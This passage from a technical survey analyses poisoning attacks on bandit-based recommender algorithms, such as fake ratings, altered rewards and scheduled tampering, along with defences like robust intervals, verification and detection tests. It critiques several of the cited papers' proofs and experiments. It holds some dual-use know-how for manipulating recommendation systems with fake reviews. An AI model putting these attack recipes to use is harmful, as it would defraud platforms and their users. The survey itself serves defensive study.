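A more limited attacker controls a single user's device, perhaps through malware that edits the browser's cookies, and wants the site to show that user the target. LinUCB keeps a region of plausible parameters for each arm, and the attacker can find a context that makes LinUCB choose the target only if part of the target's region lies outside the smallest convex set containing all the other regions. Under this attack, LinUCB chose the target for the infected user 88% of the time on simulated data and almost always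 on the real ratings. However, the attacker has to change the context on every visit, so the total change grows linearly with the number of visits.

### An attacker that runs its own bandit

Garcelon and colleagues' attacker reads LinUCB's internal estimates. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attacker that sees only the contexts and the learner's choices. Because it can't see rewards, it learns the learner's preferences instead of the arms' means. It attacks neural contextual bandits, which use a neural network to predict rewards from the features of each arm and user.

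The attacker first watches the learner for 400 rounds and trains its own network to predict the learner's choices. For each arm, this substitute model estimates a reward and an uncertainty, then combines them into a score like UCB's. Inferring an agent's values from its choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. Because the learner keeps changing, the attacker retrains the model every 100 rounds on the latest 400 choices.

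The attacker can attack only 200 of 5,000 rounds, so it picks those in which an attack looks likely to work, harmful to the learner and hard to detect. In each, it targets the arm that its model rates lowest. It changes each entry of the feature vector by at most 0.3, following the gradient of its substitute model. The changes are meant to get the target chosen while keeping the altered features statistically normal and avoiding sudden shifts from one attack to the next.

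The best balance among these aims depends on the learner, so the attacker finds it with its own bandit algorithm, GP-UCB, whose arms are sets of three weights between 0 and 1. GP-UCB fits a smooth surface to the results of past attacks, then tries the weights with the highest predicted result plus a margin for uncertainty.

Theorem 5.4 bounds the attacker's regret, measured against the best weights for each situation. The bound grows more slowly than the number of attacks only if the substitute model can represent the learner's behavior exactly. Otherwise a linear term remains, which Telikani and Gandomi put at no more than 4 over 200 attacks. The bound also contains a factor $\gamma_n$ of order $(\log n)^{D+1}$, where $D$ is the number of inputs to the surface. By the paper's definitions, $D$ is 15, so for 200 attacks $(\log n)^{D+1}$ is in the hundreds of billions, and the theorem gives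 no useful guarantee unless the unstated constant is tiny.

The guarantee about the damage, Theorem 5.2, has a more basic problem. It says that the learner's regret is at least the number of attacks times an average margin, minus some error terms. The margin in each round is

$$\text{gap between the best arm and the target} \;-\; 2L \times \text{largest allowed change},$$

where $L$ limits how fast rewards can vary with the features. Telikani and Gandomi take a positive margin to mean that the allowed change is large enough to close the gap. But a change can raise the target's predicted reward and lower the best arm's by at most $L$ times its size each. It can therefore reverse the ranking of an accurate learner only if the gap is *smaller* than the subtracted term. The sign appears to be the wrong way round. Taken literally, the bound is highest for an attacker who changes nothing.

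The experiments are better evidence. Telikani and Gandomi used restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens and a collection of real and fake news articles, with ten candidates per round. On Yelp, 79% of attacks succeeded against NeuralUCB, a neural version of UCB, compared with 66% against neural Thompson sampling and 53% against R-NeuralUCB, which gives less weight to suspicious data. Against the robust learners, the attacker's bandit put more weight on avoiding detection.

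The paper reports inconsistent figures for the damage. For 200 attacks on R-NeuralUCB with the Yelp data, different tables give the learner's regret as 393, 573, 616 and 673. The best competing attack reaches 231 in the table with the 393 figure, and a competitor reaches 211 in a table with the 616 figure. The new attack does more damage in all the comparisons, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, somewhere between 1.7 and 2.9 times.

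One set of tests replaced parts of the attack one at a time. The full attack produced a regret of 673, which fell to 198 with random weights, 287 with fixed equal weights, 289 with a random choice of rounds, and 134 with random changes to the features. The attacker's own bandit therefore contributes a good deal, but the substitute model is also necessary. Giving the attacker the true rewards unexpectedly lowered the regret to 628, although the difference is within the reported variation.

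The learner can lose at most 1 per round in these experiments, so the attacked rounds account for at most 200 of the total loss of 673. Most of the loss must come from the other 4,800 rounds, in which the learner sees genuine features but has already trained on altered ones. Theorem 5.2 counts only losses in the attacked rounds, so it leaves out what seems to be most of the damage.

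## Attacks by fake records, and attacks without watching the learner

Zeng and colleagues consider the usual attack model unrealistic because few attackers can rewrite the rewards that real users generate. They instead study an attacker who adds fake records, for example by using fake accounts to review meals that nobody ate.

In the *fake data injection* model, every real reward reaches the learner unchanged, but the attacker can at any time add a record consisting of an arm and an invented reward. The learner treats this record as a pull of that arm. Like altering a real reward, adding a fake record changes the arm's average, but it also raises the arm's pull count, which shrinks UCB's exploration bonus.

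The November 2026 version of their paper measures the size of an attack both by the number of fake records and by the sum of the distances between each invented reward and its arm's true mean. For a headline with a click rate of 0.6, an invented non-click counts as 1 by the first measure and 0.6 by the second. The number of records is probably closer to what a fraudster pays for.

The attacker still has to read the learner's data, since the attacks below use every arm's pull count and average reward. An outsider could plausibly do this with public reviews, but can't normally see a site's click logs.

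### One extreme record

Suppose at first that the invented reward can be any number. The attacker picks a parameter $\delta_0 > 0$ and waits until the learner has pulled a non-target arm $i$ exactly $N = \lceil \log T/\delta_0^2 \rceil$ times. It then adds one record, chosen to bring the arm's average down to

$$\hat\ell_K = \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - 3\sigma\delta_0.$$

A reward of $(N+1)\hat\ell_K - N\hat\mu_i$ brings arm $i$'s average to $\hat\ell_K$. The attack by Jun and colleagues would produce the same average with a fixed margin of $3\sigma\delta_0$.

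One record is enough because of the *suppression lemma*, the limit on UCB's return mentioned earlier. As under that attack, UCB can return to the arm only once its bonus exceeds the margin, provided the attacker's confidence radii hold. In a later round $s$, the learner therefore still avoids arm $i$ if

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log s}{N}} < 3\sigma\delta_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < e^{N\delta_0^2}.$$

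The waiting period makes $N\delta_0^2$ at least $\log T$, which puts the learner's return after the end of the run.

In the running example with 100,000 rounds, the learner pulls the target once and then stays with arm 1 until the attack. If all rewards equal their means, the choice of $\delta_0$ has these effects:

| $\delta_0$ | Pulls of arm 1 before the attack | Invented reward | Distance from arm 1's mean |
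|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 | −84 | 85 |
| 1 | 12 | −24 | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | −7.9 | 8.9 |
| 3.4 | 1 | −4.3 | 5.3 |

A long wait raises the attack cost because the single fake record has to offset all the genuine rewards before it. At $\delta_0 = 3.4$, about $\sqrt{\log T}$, the attacker waits for only one pull. In general, setting $\delta_0$ to about $\sqrt{\log T}$ gives an attack cost that grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$, as in the best attacks that alter UCB's rewards.

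### Records inside the allowed range

A review site won't accept a rating of −24 stars. When rewards can't go below $r_{\min}$, the attacker replaces the extreme record with many records at $r_{\min}$. Averaging $n$ of them with $N$ genuine rewards brings the arm down to $\hat\ell_K$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\hat\mu_i - \hat\ell_K}{\hat\ell_K - r_{\min}}\,N.$$

Identical ratings would look suspicious, so the attacker can also mix ratings, provided their average is below $\hat\ell_K$. It then needs more of them.

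No number of records can push an average below $r_{\min}$, so $\hat\ell_K$ has to be above it. Zeng and colleagues guarantee this by assuming

$$r_{\min} < \mu_K - 3\beta(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0.$$

The 2025 version of the paper set $\delta_0$ near $\sqrt{\log T}$ and claimed a cost of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ for bounded feedback too. But the last term in the assumption then grows without limit, so no fixed range can satisfy the assumption for large $T$. If rewards in the running example can't go below −2, this choice of $\delta_0$ is allowed only up to about 280,000 rounds. The current version no longer states the $\sqrt{\log T}$ cost, but it still says that increasing $\delta_0$ beyond $\sqrt{\log T}$ doesn't help further.

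With a constant $\delta_0$, the attacker waits for a number of pulls proportional to $\log T$, then adds a proportional number of fake records. The attack still succeeds, with an attack cost of order $\log T$ per arm. This is consistent with the lower bound for bounded rewards in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*.

The theorem doesn't cover clicks even when $\delta_0$ is constant. With the safe value $\sigma = 1/2$, the term $3\beta(1)$ is at least 3.4 for every error probability the theorem allows, while clicks range from 0 to 1. The term covers the worst case, in which the attacker has seen a single reward from the target. An attacker can wait until it has seen more rewards from the target, but the learner keeps collecting genuine clicks on the other arm while it waits.

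In the earlier example, two headlines have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the learner runs for a million rounds, and the second headline is the target. With $\delta_0 = 0.2$, the learner reaches the required 346 pulls of the better headline after about 500 rounds, when the target has only about 150 pulls. $\hat\ell_K$ is then about −0.24, and the better headline's average cannot fall that low because a click rate is never negative. By a rough calculation, the best $\delta_0$ is about 0.07. With that value, the attacker waits for about 2,900 pulls of the better headline and adds nearly 9,000 invented non-clicks. If it had known the target's click rate in advance, about 400 pulls and 690 non-clicks would have been enough.

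Most of those 690 records only offset clicks that arrived during the wait. An attacker who added non-clicks at the start would need about 125. Waiting makes sense when one extreme record can offset all the earlier rewards, but with bounded rewards it mostly increases the number of fake records needed.

### A target near the bottom of the scale

Let $G = \mu_K - r_{\min}$ be the target's height above the floor and $m = 3\sigma\delta_0$ the margin. Without estimation error, the number of fake records for arm $i$ is about

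$$9\sigma^2\log T \cdot \frac{\Delta_i + m}{m^2\,(G - m)}.$$

The margin has to be smaller than $G$, so for a target near the floor the smallest achievable number of fake records grows like $\Delta_i \log T/G^3$. The lower bound in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, for an attacker who adds all its records before deployment, grows only like $1/G^2$. The extra factor of $\Delta_i/G$ again comes from waiting to add records. For the film *Glitter*, which 1.6% of viewers liked, and a single competitor that 70% liked, the formula gives more than 30 million fake ratings over a million rounds.

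For such a target, the attacker must also add good ratings to it. *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves that, when the target is close enough to the floor, any attack on UCB that uses nearly the fewest possible records must place about two-thirds of them on the target. The earlier figure for this strategy, about 124,000 records with ten arms and a million rounds, would then consist of roughly 82,000 good ratings for the target and 41,000 bad ones spread over its nine competitors.

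The split depends on how the target's lead affects the number of records of each kind. Raising the lead by 1% takes 1% more favorable records but about 2% fewer bad ones, because the number of bad records needed to shrink UCB's bonus is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. The total is lowest when these two changes cancel, so the target gets twice as many records as all its competitors together. Against epsilon-greedy, the number of bad records is inversely proportional to the lead itself, and the paper's attack divides its records evenly.

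This resembles actual fraud more closely than an attack made only of bad reviews does. The paper cites research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

### Slow injection and other learners

A sudden wave of one-star reviews may trigger a filter, so Zeng and colleagues also describe an attack that adds at most $f$ records to an arm at a time and then pauses. After each batch, the learner will not pull that arm until a round given by the suppression lemma, and the attacker must add the next batch before that round.

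This works only if the first batch puts the arm's average well below the target's. The printed formula for the pause squares the difference between the two averages, so it also returns a pause when the arm still looks better than the target. In the headline example, adding ten non-clicks to 346 genuine records lowers the better headline's average only from 0.60 to 0.58. The learner would keep choosing it over a target at 0.50, and each genuine click would undo part of the attack. To bring the average below 0.50, the attacker has to add more than one non-click for every five genuine pulls, which a limit of ten records per hundred rounds would never allow.

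Restaurants also receive reviews from customers the site didn't send. Zeng and colleagues note that these reviews dilute the fake records too. If these reviews arrive at a steady rate, the number of fake records the attacker needs may grow linearly with $T$.

For learners other than UCB, they assume a limit $B_i$ on how many more times the learner will pull an arm once its average stays below the best one. Let $U_i$ be the arm's genuine average plus two confidence radii, and $L_K$ the target's average minus two. The attacker then adds more than

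$$\frac{U_i - L_K}{L_K - r_{\min}}\,(N_i + B_i)$$

records at $r_{\min}$, where $N_i$ counts the genuine pulls so far. It thereby pays in advance for the genuine rewards still to come. For epsilon-greedy with two arms and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the limit is about 13 further pulls in 100,000 rounds, more than twice the expected number.

The definition doesn't fit UCB as well as they suggest, because it requires no minimum distance between the averages. UCB pulls an arm whose average is only slightly below the highest almost as often as it pulls the leading arm. The limit they derive for UCB therefore includes a fixed distance, which the attacker needs additional records to maintain. ACE's shrinking margin caused the same difficulty.

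### The film-rating experiment

The November 2026 version tests the attacks on ten films from the MovieLens data, with ratings converted to 0 or 1 and the least popular film as the target. The runs last up to a million rounds, and the slow attack may add ten records at a time. With $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1/2$, UCB chose the target in an average of 99.68% of a million rounds over 20 runs, under both the immediate and the slow attack. It chose the target in 0.02% of rounds when the same fake records arrived at random times.

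The fake rewards probably weren't valid ratings. A share of 99.68% leaves about 3,200 records for the other nine films, and the waiting periods alone account for 9 × 346 = 3,114 of them, which leaves about ten fake records per film. Adding ten zeros to 346 genuine ratings would lower a film's average by less than 3%, but the attack has to bring it at least 0.3 below the target's. The theorem's assumption also suggests that the rewards weren't valid ratings, because with these settings it requires $r_{\min}$ to be below −4.7 even for a film that everybody likes.

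A companion test on Thompson sampling shows this more clearly. The target had a mean of 0.45, and the other nine arms had means of up to 0.9. The learner chose the target in 99.99% of rounds after an average of 17.65 fake records, or about two for each of the other arms. Each of those arms also had 14 genuine rewards, so two zeros would have lowered the best arm's average only to about 0.79. The experiments support the suppression lemma, but they don't show how well the attack works with rewards that a real site would accept. They also hardly test slow injection, because the Thompson sampling attack never needed a full batch of ten.

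The comparison with random timing shows that fake records have to come early, but not that the attacker has to watch the learner to place them. A random moment typically falls around the middle of the run, when the learner has already collected hundreds of thousands of genuine ratings for the best film. An attacker could also place the records early by following a fixed schedule.

### An attack on a fixed schedule

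Xu and colleagues designed an attack of this kind. Their attacker never sees which arm the learner picks, but it does see the reward that every arm would have given and may change any of these rewards to another value between 0 and 1. They measure the attack by the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any reward, including rounds when the learner picks an arm whose reward is intact. An attacker who tried to lower non-target rewards throughout the run would therefore be counted as attacking in every round.

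The attack has three phases:

1. For $C_1$ rounds, every arm's reward is 0.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, the target's reward is 1 and every other arm's reward is 0.
3. For the rest of the run, the attacker does nothing.

The attacker doesn't need to observe the learner because the attack makes the learner's behavior predictable. In the first phase, all arms give a reward of 0, so UCB divides its pulls evenly among them and each arm ends the phase with about $C_1/K$ zeros. In the second phase, only the target gives positive rewards, so the learner mostly pulls it. When genuine rewards return, the target's average moves toward its true mean $\mu_K$. The other arms still have averages of 0, with enough samples to make their confidence intervals narrow.

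The paper's version of UCB has a bonus of $\sqrt{(\log T)/n}$ after $n$ pulls. An arm with $n$ zeros stays below the target if this bonus is less than $\mu_K$, so each arm needs about $\log T/\mu_K^2$ zeros. The whole attack needs on the order of $K\log T/\mu_K^2$ altered rounds, and the same order suffices against Thompson sampling.

In the simulation, the better arm had a mean of 0.9 and the target 0.8, and the run lasted 50,000 rounds. The formula gives 17 zeros per arm, matching the 34 rounds of the first phase. Raising the average of 17 zeros to 0.8 takes 68 ones, close to the 66 rounds of the second phase. After these 100 rounds, UCB almost never returned to the better arm, and neither did Thompson sampling under the same schedule.

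The attack on epsilon-greedy took 300 altered rounds. The learner keeps exploring the other arms after the attack ends, so the early zeros have to outweigh all the genuine rewards it later collects from them. With a constant exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the attack alters on the order of $T\varepsilon/\mu_K$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

Xu and colleagues also prove a broader but weaker result about learners that choose arms using only each arm's average reward and pull count. For every such learner with sublinear regret, there is some bandit problem on which attacking a vanishing share of rounds causes linear regret. The result doesn't cover Exp3, which doesn't use averages and has a guarantee that holds for arbitrary reward sequences. Ma and Zhou's attack, which defeated Exp3, lowers the other arms' rewards for the whole run. Its total change to the rewards was small only because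 they didn't count changes to rewards that the learner never received.

*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025) extends the approach to learners that choose an ordered list of items instead of a single arm. It gives one attack for each of two UCB-style ranking algorithms.

### What the attacker gains by watching

The schedule depends on $\mu_K$, so an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment has to learn at least that number. Xu and colleagues have the attacker extend the first phase until a lower bound on $\mu_K$ is at least half the true value. Their stopping rule uses the number of times the learner has picked the target, which this attacker is assumed not to see. The attacker can count rounds instead, because in their model it sees the target's genuine reward in every round. In the simulated example, the first phase would then last about 150 rounds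 instead of 34.

When rewards have a lower bound, watching the learner hardly reduces the order of the number of changes an attacker needs. An attacker who watches and replaces each non-target reward with 0 makes on the order of $(K-1)\log T/\mu_K^2$ changes, almost the same as the scheduled attack. Without a lower bound, watching helps more, because an attacker who knows that the learner has just pulled an arm can drive that arm's average far down with one extreme reward.

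Both approaches require much more tampering when the target is near the floor. For *Glitter* with ten films and a million rounds, $K\log T/\mu_K^2$ is about 510,000 rounds, more than half the run. *Beyond Reward Suppression* confirms in simulations that the scheduled attack needs a great deal of tampering for such targets, while adding good ratings to the target before deployment still works.

The scheduled attack also has to suit the learner's algorithm and start before the learner has gathered much data. Suppose UCB had already pulled each arm 1,000 times in the example with means of 0.9 and 0.8. It would then pull the better arm in all 100 altered rounds and never see the rewards of 1 meant for the target. The better arm's average would fall from 0.90 to about 0.82, which is still higher than the target's. An attacker who watched the learner would notice this and continue, but one following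 the schedule would stop after 100 rounds without knowing that the attack had failed.

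## What learners can do against such attackers

Most of the learners in the earlier sections treat every reward as genuine. A learner designed to withstand tampering can do much better, but how much depends on whether the attacker acts before or after seeing the learner's chosen arm.

### Attackers that must commit first

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents a learner for the weak adversary. In each round, the learner first fixes the probability of choosing each arm. The attacker sees these probabilities and every arm's genuine reward, and can alter any of the rewards before the learner draws an arm. The corruption level $C$ is the sum of each round's largest alteration, whether or not the learner draws the altered arm.

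One example is a bot that keeps searching for a term that triggers a competitor's ad but never clicks on the ad. The bot has to load the page before it knows which ad will appear, so it wastes some visits on other ads. A strong adversary, such as someone who edits the click records afterwards, doesn't waste any effort on other ads.

If the learner is deterministic, a weak adversary can do as much damage as a strong one. Against UCB, for example, it can work out the next choice in advance and alter only that arm's reward. The learner therefore has to randomize and keep testing arms that look bad. BARBAR, from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), does both. It picks arms at random in epochs of increasing length, and each arm's expected number of pulls in an epoch is inversely proportional to the square of its estimated distance from the best arm. After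 each epoch, it estimates every arm again from that epoch's rewards alone, so it never drops an arm for good.

Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds, the learner picks a bad-looking arm in 100 of them, and the attacker can make 100 alterations of size 1. A weak adversary has to choose its 100 rounds without knowing when the learner will pick that arm. Only about one of its alterations hits the arm, which moves the arm's average by about 0.01. A strong adversary can wait for the learner to pick the arm and alter all 100 of those pulls, which moves the average by 1.

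Lykouris and colleagues instead randomize among several copies of an elimination algorithm, which tries all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once it is clearly worse than another. In each round the learner picks one copy at random, and it picks some copies much less often than others. A copy that runs in one round out of a thousand receives about a thousandth of the corruption on average, so its conclusions are more reliable. When it drops an arm, the copies that run more often drop that arm too. The learner doesn't need to know $C$, but its regret bound grows in proportion to $C$ times the usual regret.

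BARBAR improves this to a sum, with regret at most of order $KC + (\log T)^2$, according to *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. A weak adversary therefore needs a budget proportional to $T$ to cause linear regret, whereas a strong one needs only about $\log T$ against ordinary learners. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) mentions later adaptations of BARBAR for pairwise comparisons and for cooperating learners, and adds one for lists that a user reads from the top.

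### Why low regret helps a strong adversary

No learner can match these results against a strong adversary. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proved that a learner with near-optimal regret of order $\sqrt T$ without an attack suffers linear regret once the attacker's budget, which the learner doesn't know, reaches order $\sqrt T$. Zuo states more generally that a strong adversary with a budget of order $R(T)$ can force linear regret on a learner whose regret is $R(T)$ without an attack.

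An example with two headlines and two possible situations shows why. In the first situation, nobody attacks, and the click rates are 0.5 for headline A and 0.4 for headline B. The learner loses 0.1 clicks on average each time it shows B, so a learner with regret $R$ shows B about $10R$ times. In the second, B's true click rate is 0.6, but an attacker erases a third of its clicks at random. The learner receives the same kind of data as before, so it again shows B about $10R$ times. The attacker erases an average of 0.2 clicks per showing, or about $2R$ in total, and the learner shows A, which is now the worse headline, in almost all rounds.

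For UCB over a million rounds, with the bonus used earlier and $\sigma = 1/2$, $R$ is about 310. The attacker erases about 620 clicks, and the site loses almost 100,000 clicks.

The attacker has to alter feedback only when the learner checks the headline that the attack makes look bad, which a learner with low regret rarely does. As with Exp3 and ExpRb, checking more often forces the attacker to alter more feedback but raises the learner's regret when nobody attacks. He and colleagues note that a learner that accepts higher regret without an attack, such as $T^{0.75}$, may still have sublinear regret under attacks that make a near-optimal learner's regret linear.

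The same disguise is hardly practical for a weak adversary. If the learner chooses at random when to show B, the attacker has to tamper with B's clicks in every round in which B might appear, which means erasing about 200,000 clicks over a million rounds.

### Wider confidence intervals

A learner that knows an upper bound $C$ on a strong adversary's budget can allow for it. Wang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, do this with an elimination algorithm. Like MOUCB, the defence against swapped actions, it allows for the largest shift the attacker could cause, which here is $C/n$ for an average of $n$ rewards. This widens every confidence interval from about $\sqrt{(\log T)/n}$ to

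$$\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}} + \frac{C}{n},$$

up to constants, and drops an arm when its interval lies entirely below another arm's. With these intervals, the attacker can't trick the learner into dropping the best arm.

The price follows from the number of pulls before an arm is dropped. If an arm is worse than the best by $d$, both terms have to shrink below a fraction of $d$. This takes on the order of $(\log T)/d^2 + C/d$ pulls, and each of them costs $d$. Summed over the arms, the regret is at most of order

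$$\sum_i \frac{\log T}{d_i} + KC.$$

The factor $K$ reflects the strong adversary's advantage. Suppose that one of $K$ headlines always gets a click and the others never do, and that the attacker erases the first $C$ clicks. The learner can't recognise the good headline until it has shown it more than $C$ times. Since it doesn't know which headline is good, it typically has to show about half of the others as often. A weak adversary could also hide all clicks for $C$ rounds, but from then on the learner would see every click on the good headline.

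The learner incurs most of this extra regret even without an attack, because the wider intervals delay elimination. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the previous argument, because the learner's regret without an attack is already of order $KC$, and only an attack budget of that size or larger is certain to defeat the learner.

If the budget $C$ is unknown, the learner can't set the width of its intervals in advance. Wang and colleagues give two algorithms for this case. One eliminates arms in phases and has regret of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The other runs copies of the known-budget algorithm with different guesses for $C$, learns which copy to use, and has regret of order $KC\sqrt T$.

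The table compares the bounds for ten arms and a million rounds. The last two columns omit constants and logarithmic factors. Nine of the arms are each worse than the best by 0.1, so no learner can lose more than 100,000, and any bound above that is useless.

| Budget $C$ | $C$ known | $C$ unknown, $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$ | $C$ unknown, $KC\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 4,200 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 1,700 | 12,000 | 300,000 |
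| 100 | 2,400 | 103,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 10 million | 10 million |

If the learner knows the budget, the guarantee remains useful until $C$ is a substantial fraction of $T/K$. Otherwise, the better of the two bounds becomes useless when $C$ approaches $\sqrt{T/K}$ or, as here, somewhat earlier. For a fixed number of arms, this agrees with the $\sqrt T$ limit of He and colleagues. The learner also loses its logarithmic guarantee, because the bound includes $\sqrt{KT}$ even if $C$ is zero.

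Many of the attacks in earlier sections use a total corruption of between 2 and a few hundred. A learner designed to tolerate that much corruption would stop them, but an attacker with a larger budget could use more.

Learners that use features need a different correction, because one altered reward affects the estimates for many arms. A reward influences LinUCB most when its features point in a direction about which the learner has little data, so He et al. give such rewards less weight in the regression. If $\|x\|$ measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about features $x$, a reward gets the weight $\min(1, \alpha/\|x\|)$. An alteration of size $c$ then adds at most about $\alpha c$ to the error, so an attacker with total budget $C$ adds at most about $\alpha C$. With $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt d/C$ for $d$ features, tampering adds no more to the error than ordinary noise does, and the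 regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T + dC$, up to logarithmic factors. If $C$ is unknown, the learner can assume a budget of $\sqrt T$, which gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$ for any actual budget up to that size.

### Exploring forever

Zuo accepts that sublinear regret is out of reach and asks instead what share of the best possible reward a learner can secure. A learner has a *competitive ratio* of $1-\epsilon$ if its total reward, measured by the true means, is at least

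$$(1-\epsilon)\,T\mu^* - o(T).$$

The simplest defence is to choose each arm, except the one with the highest average reward so far, with a fixed probability $\rho = \epsilon/K$ in each round. The arm with the highest average gets the remaining probability. This is epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate, so its regret is linear even without an attack.

That constant exploration also defeats the attacker. If an arm is worse than the best by $d$ and the attacker has a total budget of $C$, then after about $C/(\rho d)$ rounds the learner has pulled every arm at least about $C/d$ times. The attacker can then shift any average by only a fraction of $d$, so the learner recognises the better arm. If $C$ grows more slowly than $T$, this happens after a vanishing share of the run. From then on, the learner loses reward only in its exploration rounds, which make up a share of less than $\epsilon$.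 The guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and holds with probability at least $1 - 1/T$ for a large enough $T$.

Zuo also shows that no learner can guarantee avoiding the loss of a constant share of the reward. For any learner, there is a fixed $\epsilon > 0$ and an attack with a sublinear budget that keeps the competitive ratio at or below $1-\epsilon$ over arbitrarily long runs. If the learner has linear regret without an attack, it already loses such a share. Otherwise, the attack on low-regret learners applies.

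In Zuo's experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and changed every 1 from the better arm to 0 until the budget ran out. Learners that explored more found the better arm sooner but collected less reward in the long run. By a simple calculation, the attacker's budget should last for about 2,000 pulls of the better arm. The learner then needs about 1,330 more pulls with unaltered rewards to lift the arm's average above 0.2. A learner that explores with probability $\rho$ would recover after about $3{,}330/\rho$ rounds.

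| $\rho$ | Round of recovery | Reward under attack | Reward without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | After the end of the run | 20,600 | 49,400 |
| 0.05 | 67,000 | 30,500 | 48,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 39,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.2 | 17,000 | 41,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.3 | 11,000 | 39,700 | 41,000 |

The best possible reward is 50,000. Without an attack, a learner with $\rho = 0.1$ would lose 3,000 of it, and UCB would lose about 90. Under this attack, UCB would keep choosing the inferior arm and collect little more than 20,000. The advantage of constant exploration grows in longer runs if the attacker's budget stays the same. In a million rounds, the learner with $\rho = 0.1$ would still recover by about round 33,000 and would collect 92% of the best possible reward.

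Zuo's other defence chooses each arm with a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\hat\mu_i/\hat\mu_{\max})$, where $\hat\mu_{\max}$ is the highest average. It explores close competitors often and clearly inferior arms rarely, which reduces the loss from exploration. But an arm whose average the attacker has pushed down to zero also looks clearly inferior, so with two arms and $\lambda = 14$, the learner would try it only about once in a million rounds. A smaller $\lambda$ speeds up the recovery but raises the permanent loss, as a larger $\rho$ does.

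### Buying untampered rewards

All the defences so far fail if the attacker can alter every reward, because the learner then has nothing reliable to learn from. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* therefore lets the learner obtain some rewards that the attacker can't alter, through a secure channel or an audit. Verification is limited, so the learner decides in each round whether to use it.

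Surprisingly few verified rewards are enough. A method called Secure-ETC explores all the arms, verifies every reward during this phase, and stops when it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most $1/T$. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so altering them has no effect. If arm $i$ is worse than the best by $d_i$, the expected number of verifications is at most of order

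$$\sum_i \frac{\log T}{d_i^2},$$

and the regret is of order $\sum_i (\log T)/d_i$, the same as for a good learner without an attack. This holds whatever the attacker does and however large its budget is.

For two headlines with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and a million rounds, Hoeffding's bound gives about 1,400 verified showings of each, which together make up less than 0.3% of all rounds. This assumes that the learner is given the difference in click rates in advance; otherwise it needs several times as many. It also needs many more when the click rates are closer, such as roughly 10,000 verified showings of each to separate the best and worst of the three New York water headlines.

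Secure-ETC might never leave the exploration phase in an unlucky run. Secure-UCB, a variant of UCB with verification, avoids this and has bounds of the same order.

The paper also proves that the learner needs nearly as many verifications as this. If it makes fewer than order $(\log T)^{1-\alpha}$ verifications for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then for any chosen power $b > 1$ an attacker can force regret of at least order $(\log T)^b$. Like the paper's lower bound on the attack cost, this result falls slightly short of a full $\log T$ bound.

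These results assume the learner can verify as often as it needs to. If it has a fixed number $B$ of verifications and the attacker's budget is unlimited, the paper proves a worst-case regret of at least order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. With ten arms and 10,000 verifications, the learner has about 1,000 reliable rewards per arm, which leaves an error of about 0.03 in each average. An attacker can hide any smaller difference, and over a million rounds a difference of 0.03 adds up to a regret of about 30,000. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the total is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. This is consistent with the logarithmic result because that result treats the differences between the arms as fixed while $T$ grows.

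Verification also helps against an attacker with a limited budget. Secure-BARBAR, a modified BARBAR, uses the verified rewards to keep its other estimates in check. If an arm's average in an epoch strays too far from its verified average, the learner moves it back to the edge of the plausible range. Against a weak adversary with total budget $C$, the part of its regret due to the attack is then at most of order

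$$K\min\left(C,\ T\sqrt{K/B}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors, so it stops growing once $C$ is large. The paper outlines a similar result against a strong adversary when the learner knows $C$. For an unknown $C$, whether limited verification can improve on the existing bounds against a strong adversary remains open.

### Detecting an attack

The consistency test described earlier checks whether all of an arm's confidence intervals share a point, and using it does not increase the learner's regret. Wang and colleagues derive it in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* from tests of homogeneity, which check whether a series of measurements comes from a single distribution.

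The test limits the attacker because the first reward restricts the arm's later averages. In the running example, arm 1's first reward is about 1, and the first interval's lower end is about 0.69. After 100 pulls, the interval has a radius of 0.05, so the arm's average has to stay above 0.64 to avoid an alarm. Because the target's mean is 0, the attacker can't make arm 1 look worse than the target without being detected.

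Wang and colleagues prove this for UCB and for epsilon-greedy with a shrinking exploration rate. If the first arm's recorded reward exceeds the target's mean by more than $\beta(1)$ and the test raises no alarm, then with high probability either the target gets only a small share of the pulls or the attack cost is linear in $T$. The result covers ACE and the attacks by Jun and colleagues on both learners. In the earlier simulations, the alarm usually came so early that the target's pulls never grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

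An attack can escape detection if the first reward is low or the target is nearly as good as the arms it has to beat, because the required change then fits within the learner's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues construct attacks for this case that succeed with a total change to the rewards that grows logarithmically over time. They also show that attacks on some randomized learners can escape detection even when neither condition holds. The test also can't detect a change that is the same for all of an arm's rewards.

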